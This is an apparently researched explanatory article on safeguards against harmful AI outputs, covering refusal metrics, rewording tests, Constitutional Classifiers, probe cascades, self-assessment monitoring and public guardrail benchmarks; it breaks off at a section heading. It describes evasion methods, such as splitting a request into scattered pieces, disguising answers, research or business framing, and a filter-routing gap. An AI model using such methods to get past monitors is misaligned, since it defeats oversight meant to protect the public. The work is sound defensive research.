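# Blocking harmful outputs at inference time or by editing a model's weights: testing, rewording and rollback

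## Where a refusal can be put, and what to ask of it

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Developers want refusals for some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stealing passwords, and can get them in two broad ways. They can act at inference time, when a trained language model is answering a request, by giving the model instructions or putting a filter around it. Or they can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns input into output.

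Large assistants usually block harmful outputs both in the model's weights and at inference time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety note on the model GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. Making a small edit to a model that has already finished training is a narrower technique, so far used mainly in research on small open models. For any of these, a developer needs to know how to test the refusal, whether it holds when a user rewords the request, and how to undo it if it goes wrong.

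### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted assistant, one that runs on a company's servers, for a program that steals saved passwords. The operator's software first assembles the model's input by placing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the user's words. It may also add earlier turns, files or search results. Some requests fail at this point for reasons that have little to do with harm. For example, the programming interface to the Claude models returns an error code when input fails a validation check, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

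The request then goes to an input classifier, which is a guardrail model (also called a safety classifier), a separate model that reads inputs or outputs to determine whether to block them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that reads only the user's prompt and labels it safe or unsafe, with a policy category, before the assistant's model generates any output. The checks on Claude Opus 5 also cover memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

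The operator chooses what happens after a positive verdict. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, the most common choice is to stop the request and return a fixed refusal. Its experiments also covered two softer options, which were adding a cautionary system prompt and letting the model answer, or rewriting harmful parts of the finished answer. The softer options gave the best overall results on the two models tested.

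If the password request passes the input classifier, the model starts to write. It may refuse in its reply, either because the system prompt instructs it to or because of refusal training, which is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on many examples so that the model itself declines harmful requests. A single reply doesn't show which of these caused the refusal. Some guardrails also operate on the model's internal state while it writes. OpenAI added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6.

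An output classifier checks the reply as it is generated and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any text that arrived before the cut. Developers can also have the interface retry a blocked request on another Claude model, often a less capable one, so the user may still get an answer. Testers therefore have to specify whether they are counting refusals by one part of the system or by the whole system.

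### Training, editing and steering

Refusal training changes a model's weights, and the developer saves the result as a new checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, but researchers don't call this an edit. A training run uses many examples, adjusts weights across much of the model, and is supposed to affect behaviour well beyond those examples. A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a finished model's weights, meant to alter one behaviour. The editor typically works from few examples and chooses a site, such as one layer or a handful of components. If *W* is the original weights, the edited model runs on *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* is zero outside the chosen site. The distinction is a convention, and a short training run confined to one layer could be called either.

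An adapter is a small set of extra weights, used alongside the main ones, that a developer can switch on or off. It has much the same effect as adding a Δ*W* but leaves the original weights unchanged.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. At some layer, the steering code replaces the list of numbers *h* that the model has computed with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with refusing and α sets the strength. Steering is therefore an inference-time method, but it needs access to the model's internal state, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

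### Two rates, and why one is useless alone

The harmful-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. An invented test runs three systems on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| System | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Balanced score |
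|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Selective | 90 | 30 | 90% | 3% | 0.93 |

A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful-refusal rate but is useless. The last column therefore combines the harmful-refusal rate, *H*, with the over-refusal rate, *O*, using a formula from *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models. The score is 2*H*(1 − *O*) / (*H* + 1 − *O*), which is zero if the model refuses no harmful requests or refuses every harmless one.

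Other papers report an F1 score instead. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts a refused harmful request as a correct detection and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. The selective system scores 0.82 on that measure. If the test set had 100 harmless prompts instead of 1,000 and both refusal rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise to 0.93. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

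The mixture matters even more in use. If one real request in a thousand is harmful, then in a million requests the selective system stops 900 harmful ones and turns away 29,970 harmless ones, about 33 for each harmful request it stops. An over-refusal rate of 3% looks small only on the test set. (Many over-refusal tests deliberately use harmless prompts that look dangerous, so their rates run higher than ordinary traffic would give.)

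A single crude control that makes a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that steering one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, toward refusal cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.50% to 14.06%, but also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.29% to 38.36%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests rose with steering strength, α. The gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as α grew further.

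Across the 21 models audited in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (*r* = −0.032). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. So only some methods have this trade-off, and a fair comparison has to fix one rate before ranking systems on the other. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a weight-editing paper, does this by capping over-refusal at 10%.

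Refusal and unsafe help need separate scores, because some replies do neither. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored both in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of their harmful prompts in the original wording and gave usable harmful content for 14.9%, so at least 13.7% of replies neither refused nor helped. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as harmful would have nearly doubled the apparent rate of harmful help. Simple searches for stock phrases missed most soft refusals. The judge model that replaced them agreed closely with a human annotator (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 on refusals, where 1 is perfect).

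### What a developer can test separately

A guardrail model takes in text and returns a verdict, so a developer can test it on labelled prompts without running the assistant. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define them as mechanisms that leave the underlying model's weights unchanged. They distinguish the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, from the attack success rate, which is the share that end in harmful output from the whole system. An attack succeeds only if both the guardrail and the model's own refusals fail.

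Suppose a guardrail lets through 20 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 15 of those 20. The guardrail's pass rate is 20%, and the attacks' success rate is 5%. A developer who has only tested each part alone can't calculate the success rate by multiplying the two failure rates, because the model may well be bad at refusing the same requests that the guardrail misses. Testing the parts separately helps locate a fault, but developers still have to test the assembled system.

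For the same reason, a new guardrail version needs new tests, first of its two rates and then of the full path, but the model's answers to requests the guardrail passes unaltered don't change. Wang and colleagues also check how much delay and memory the guardrail adds.

A system prompt has no behaviour without a model, so the natural test is to run the same model with and without it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 and found that the safety instructions in its consumer app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests over the bare interface. Since the model reads those instructions before every request, changing the prompt can also alter its answers to harmless requests, and the new tests have to include these.

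A weight edit adds no separate component to measure, so the developer can only compare the edited model with the original. The comparison has to include ordinary abilities such as arithmetic and translation, because the edited weights may also be used for those. Refusal training requires the same comparison on a larger scale. With any method, developers also need to recheck old failures. After a change, OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests, to make sure that Astra's safeguards still cover every jailbreak (an input made to get past safeguards) from previous rounds.

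### Four grades of rewording

Rewording is any change in how a request is expressed that keeps its aim. Studies that call a refusal "robust" have often tested quite different things, so it helps to distinguish four grades.

Plain paraphrase changes the words of a request but keeps its language and apparent purpose. A new prompt format changes the layout, the instructions around the request, or the form of answer the user demands. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of wrongful refusals on text-labelling tasks, varied the two independently by combining each of three phrasings of the task with each of three response formats, from free explanation to a forced choice between two options.

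Translating a request into another language is a harder test when safety data in that language are scarce. *AfriGuard* (2026) supplies prompts in ten African languages with English translations, so testers can compare a guardrail's verdicts on the same request. Finally, adversarial framing is wording designed to mislead the safeguards, for instance by disguising the purpose or spreading it over several turns.

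Zhou and colleagues tested several of these by writing 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. No form was the most dangerous for every model. The only significant increase in unsafe answers was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

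However, the requests that got unsafe answers varied from one form to another. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to 5.4% of the requests in their original wording and to 12.4% in at least one of the five forms. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 14.9% and 27.8%. Averaged over the models, a single form exposed about 53% of the failures found with all five, and three forms exposed 85%. Repeating the original wording five times produced no new failures in the two models checked, so chance variation doesn't explain the difference in those models. Of the harmless prompts that a model answered in the original form, it refused between 6% and 18% in at least one other form.

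We can infer little about the harder grades from these numbers. Chinese has abundant training data, and results for it don't carry over to Zulu, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of a language where safety training is often weaker. The indirect questions were only mildly adversarial, and by the judge's estimate only 82.4% of them kept the harmful aim.

Adversarial testing also needs to measure the worst case. Paraphrase tests report an average over a fixed list, whereas Wang and colleagues define the attacker's problem as a search for the prompt that makes a harmful reply most probable. A safeguard can do very well on average and still do poorly in the worst case. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain on known attacks, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how well a new attack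 could work.

### What rollback restores

Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier state after a change goes wrong. An operator can roll back a system prompt by restoring the earlier text for the next request. Rolling back a guardrail means restoring the classifier's previous version or threshold, without changing the model behind it.

To undo a change to the weights, the developer reloads the earlier checkpoint on every server that runs the model. If that checkpoint predates a broad training update, the rollback also removes every improvement that came in the same update. A weight edit is easier to undo separately, because a developer who stored Δ*W* can subtract it. Rounding may leave small differences, so restoring an untouched copy of the original weights is safer. If the change is in an adapter, the developer only has to switch the adapter off.

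Who can do this depends on who controls each part of the system. A business that rents a model through an API can restore its own system prompt, but the host controls the built-in classifiers and the weights. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls all three, and the original developer can't withdraw that copy.

Some effects of a change can also persist after it is rolled back. When a blocked conversation moves to a fallback model, Anthropic's interface keeps a record of the switch for about an hour and sends later requests that have fallback enabled straight to that model. If a faulty classifier caused the block, the conversation could stay on the fallback model for a while after Anthropic restored the previous version of the classifier.

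## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a separate filter built to be tested and retrained

Constitutional Classifiers are guardrail models that Anthropic trains to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and replies that would provide it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute.

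Both versions mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs detailed, correct help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which someone with full answers completes each step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail completes it 50% of the time. If a filter lets through full answers to 60% of questions and half-detailed answers to the rest, the chance of completing one step falls only to 77%, but the chance of completing 50 steps falls by a factor of about 100,000. The true factor is probably much smaller, because the model treats the steps as independent, while a real person could recover from a mistake by asking again. Still, the model explains why a filter that leaks some answers can be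 worth having.

### From written rules to a filter

The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the assistant may and may not help with. For example, the chemical weapons constitution forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows school chemistry and questions about household products. Sharma and colleagues found that listing the permitted topics was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

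Anthropic then uses language models to turn the rules into training data. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes questions in each category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers create more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, so the filter trains on many kinds of rewording from the start. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

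The developers use these data to fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has to work while the reply is streaming to the user, so after every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

The output classifier is harder to train because the labels cover only whole replies. Let *p*ₖ be its estimate, after *k* tokens, of the probability that the reply is harmful, and let *y* be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The training loss sums the cross-entropy between *p*ₖ and *y* over every position in the reply. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Another term in the loss keeps the classifier good at predicting text. During training, the developers gradually replace *p*ₖ with the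 highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate is enough to end the reply.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For instance, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit was 5% for single-turn WildChat prompts and for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

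To cover a new kind of harm, the developers rewrite the constitution, generate new data, retrain the classifiers and set the thresholds again.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product.

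The most successful reports mostly relied on rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or on getting very long answers. Both methods exploited the automated grader, which awarded points for each expected topic in a reply, so a long answer full of general chemistry could score well without being much use to a weapon-maker. Paraphrasing can therefore mislead both the filter and the people measuring it.

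The developers then retrained the filter, with smaller classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Under the original CBRN rules, the new classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic and stopped more of the saved attacks than the prototype had. (The bounty hunters never got to attack this version, so its advantage on the attacks is less certain.)

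In the paper's main results, classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons constitution cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the lower figure as 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 production conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger rise for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

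The jailbreaks in this test were harder than plain paraphrases. The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts that used techniques the developers had kept out of the data augmentation, including some designed to beat classifiers. However, all the attempts targeted the same ten questions.

Since the output classifier works on a partial reply, it could also block a harmful reply too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 outputs from the attacks. The system blocked 96.70% of them. In 1.17% of the attempts, the text released before the block was already harmful.

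On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than the model's refusal training did. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against the same model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was low probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions.

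### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Further testing found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces and scattering them through a longer text. They could also have the model disguise its answer in language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier never received.

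These disguises make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and checks the reply as the model writes it. The existing input classifier could do this without new training. It found more of the disguised attacks, but it was larger than the old output classifier and had to process every reply, so the filter needed 50% more compute.

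### A cheap check on everything, a costlier one on a few

Cunningham and colleagues then arranged the classifiers as a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because each one leads only to another check. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. The small one used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it ran on all traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

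The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations (its internal state). At each token, the probe multiplies the activations from all layers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, *z*, which is higher when the exchange looks more harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the assistant's model has already computed the activations. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the paper's estimate is about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

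The probe's training also addresses a problem in the earlier output classifier. Harmful and harmless replies can begin with the same harmless paragraph. If training penalises every position equally, the classifier learns to give that opening a middling score when it should give a low one. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger a block. They then weight the penalty at each position by exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and scale the weights to add up to 1. A harmless opening with a low score therefore adds little to the total penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

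On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let roughly 1.4% succeed, almost matching a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores worked better than either one. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

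In the finished system, the probe runs on every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier also checks the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning it ran on real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

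The next table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (input and output classifiers = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
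|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the system uses less compute. Anthropic estimates that the total overhead would be roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

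The final design refused 0.05% of production queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the paper's own implementation of the older design. Anthropic's summary reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the original 0.38%. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all production queries refused, so it may include some harmful ones. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

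The final system has the best robustness record, but the evidence is thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No one found a universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between rounds. A bounty programme also doesn't attract every capable attacker. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

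### False blocks and misses in a million requests

A filter's threshold sets the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. Suppose a service gets *N* requests a day, a share *s* of them harmful. If the filter blocks a fraction *f* of harmless requests and misses a fraction *m* of harmful ones, it makes *N*(1 − *s*)*f* false blocks and *Nsm* misses each day.

If a system receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it gets 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. The error rates below are invented, except for the false-block rates in the last two rows, which match figures from the two papers.

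| Threshold | False-block rate | Miss rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Middle | 0.05% | 5% | 500 | 95 | 5 |
| Strict | 0.38% | 1% | 3,800 | 99 | 1 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests but adds 400 false blocks, or about 27 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops only 4 more and adds 3,300 false blocks, or 825 each. Whether the strict threshold is worthwhile depends on the harm, and a developer might accept it for nerve agents but not for pirated films.

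The choice of threshold also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the strict threshold would stop 40 more harmful requests than the middle one. The number of extra false blocks would stay about the same, at around 82 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer who expects more attacks, or more damage from each, has reason to choose a stricter threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater hacking ability, accepting more blocking of harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

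Real traffic supplies only some of the figures in this table. The production system's flag rate is an upper limit on the rate of false blocks, but it doesn't measure misses, because nobody has labelled all the traffic that the filter let through. Miss rates have to come from test attacks, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

The table also treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker can try again. If every new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would be more likely than not to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but a low miss rate per request is still much weaker protection against someone who can keep trying all day.

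### When the filter works and the system doesn't

Retraining the classifier can't fix every failure of the filter. In the 2025 bug bounty, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the content correctly. A programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs during development and concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. They recommend testing the system end to end in every environment where it runs. They also recommend having people attack the system regularly, because developers who rely only on automated tests can end up tuning the filter to a limited set of cases.

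A much larger failure came to light in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes the details from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which couldn't screen out even the less capable threat actors Anthropic plans for.

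Testing the classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this, because the traffic never reached the classifier. A developer would have to check the routing, for instance by regularly sending a known forbidden request through every route to the model, or by comparing the number of classifier verdicts with the number of replies. The same risk applies to rollback, because restoring the previous version of a filter helps only if every route then uses it.

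### Why developers keep the filter separate

The usual alternative is to train the model to refuse successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that what the model learned didn't transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They also note that models trained this way remain vulnerable to several known universal jailbreaks. Another option is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but they think current methods often fail to erase it fully. They consider filtering it out of the original training data too inflexible when threats change.

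A separate classifier is easier to change, partly because the model it guards doesn't need to be retrained. The team can alter the constitution and generate new examples without collecting data by hand, and they did this several times as they noticed weaknesses. The constitution's rules are in plain language, so people can read what the filter is supposed to block, but they still have to test it to find out what it actually blocks.

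Developers can sometimes also move a classifier from one model to another. Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference in models mattered little because the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

The linear probe is less independent of the model because its weights apply to one model's activations. A new checkpoint will generally need a new probe, or at least a new test of the old one. If Anthropic had to roll back the model, it would have to restore the matching probe too. The Haiku-based classifier doesn't have this problem because it works on text.

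OpenAI has also used a two-tier filter. Cunningham and colleagues cite the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 system cards, which are safety documents that accompany a release. A light filter first checks for high-risk subjects, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only on what the first filter selects. The GPT-5 card, as they quote it, describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology.

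Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's first tier checks for a topic. A topic filter should be easier to test, since people can usually agree on whether a question is about biology, and a plain paraphrase rarely changes that. But it sends every biology question, even a student's homework on cell division, to the more compute-intensive classifier, and a question that disguises its subject could get past it.

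### Flagging a conversation after the reply

In October 2026 Anthropic described a method called self-assessment, which uses the assistant's own model to look for misuse. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to judge the conversation. Claude returns a compact assessment of whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, the priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment.

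Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the method adds less than 2% to the computation required.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, because a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, 20 times the total number of queries that the production classifiers would block. It is much less of a problem for ranking conversations for review. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every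 night and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team.

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time block. According to 凤凰网, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which wording was blocked and try another. Silent self-assessment doesn't give them this feedback, but the user has already received the harmful reply, so the method can only help stop what comes next.

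The method changes the model's weights. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward better assessments. An operator can turn self-assessment off at once by leaving out the instruction, but this doesn't undo the changes to the weights. Each new model also needs its own test. In one comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The training seems to generalise well, since Claude still caught 80% to 90% or more of fraud cases after researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data.

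O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that has fooled the model into answering may also fool it into approving the answer. A separate classifier might be less capable, but it isn't the model that the attacker has just fooled. O'Shei expects companies to use both. Zhang and colleagues treat self-assessment as an extra layer, and report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Their 78% figure doesn't settle the objection, because it covers only conversations that the stronger classifier flagged and so leaves out any jailbreak that fooled both that classifier and the model.

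## Public guardrail models tested on reworded requests

Anthropic hasn't published the weights of its Constitutional Classifiers, so outsiders can test them only through the finished service. Other developers release guardrail models that anyone can download and add to an assistant. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, the most popular in early 2025, had about 1.26 million downloads by that February. Researchers can run as many reworded requests through these models as they like and count the errors.

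### Ten guardrails, familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others. A perfect guardrail would block 935 of the prompts and allow the other 510. Most of the prompts came from public collections: JailbreakBench (a standard test of harmful requests), two sets of known jailbreaks, and ordinary questions from OpenAssistant. Young wrote the remaining 145, nearly all of them attacks. About half of these presented a harmful request as business or academic research.

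Each model received each prompt once, with instructions to classify it, and a program converted the model's answer into "refuse" or "allow". Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3% (95% interval: 83.4% to 87.1%). WildGuard-7B and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B also exceeded 80%, but no other model scored above 63%. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 48.4%, allowing 97.3% of harmless prompts but blocking only 21.8% of harmful ones.

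Young then scored the familiar and new prompts separately. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the familiar prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that the other models also did worse on the new prompts, and concludes that the ability to handle new prompts should count for more than overall accuracy.

However, about 38% of the familiar prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that allows nearly everything will score better on the familiar group even if it is equally bad at catching harm in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this. They are calculated from Young's totals, and they are ranges because Young doesn't give separate results for the ten harmless prompts in the new group.

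| Guardrail | Accuracy, familiar prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful familiar prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

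(The collection sizes in the paper add up to 1,545, but the totals of 935 and 510 reproduce its accuracy scores, so the calculation uses those.)

Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3 got much worse at catching harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of them in both groups, so its 26-point fall comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for having the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each group and refused a third of the harmless ones.

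Young also found that two guardrails, both chat models retrained to output a verdict, sometimes answered the request instead, a failure that accuracy scores don't show. An automatic search for long, conversational replies found this in 13.6% of replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Operators can reduce the risk by never showing a guardrail's text to users and by treating anything other than a clear verdict as a failure.

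### Did the guardrails train on the test?

One explanation for the gap is contamination, meaning that test material got into the training data. The test prompts are public, so anyone collecting guardrail training data can download them. A model trained on them might recognise their wording without getting better at spotting harm in general. It would then do well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones, as Qwen3Guard did.

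But other causes would produce the same pattern. A guardrail could have been trained on many prompts in the same style without seeing the test itself. Young's new prompts are also harder, because they give a plausible professional reason for the request, while JailbreakBench mostly asks for harmful things outright. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories, 76.6% on research-framed requests and 96.8% on business-framed ones. It was also above 50% on the two sets of known jailbreaks, which were public too, so being public doesn't make a prompt easy to catch.

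The labels are another possible cause. Some of the attacks printed in the paper ask how an organisation would defend itself, or ask for a refund that a shop's policy doesn't allow. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail built to detect violence and crime may be correctly following its own policy when it allows a refund request. Public tests have this problem too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the guardrail's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on such tests and judged 51.5% to be labelling mistakes. The developers applied their own policy and had an interest in the result, so the true share may be lower.

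Young's new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, far too little to explain a 57-point fall. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would take requests the guardrail already handles and change only the wording.

Developers can also prevent some contamination when they split their own data into training and test sets. HaloGuard 1.0's developers kept each request in the same set as its harmless counterpart, altered versions and translations. With a random split, the model could have trained on one wording of a request and then been credited for recognising another.

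### The same requests with different wording

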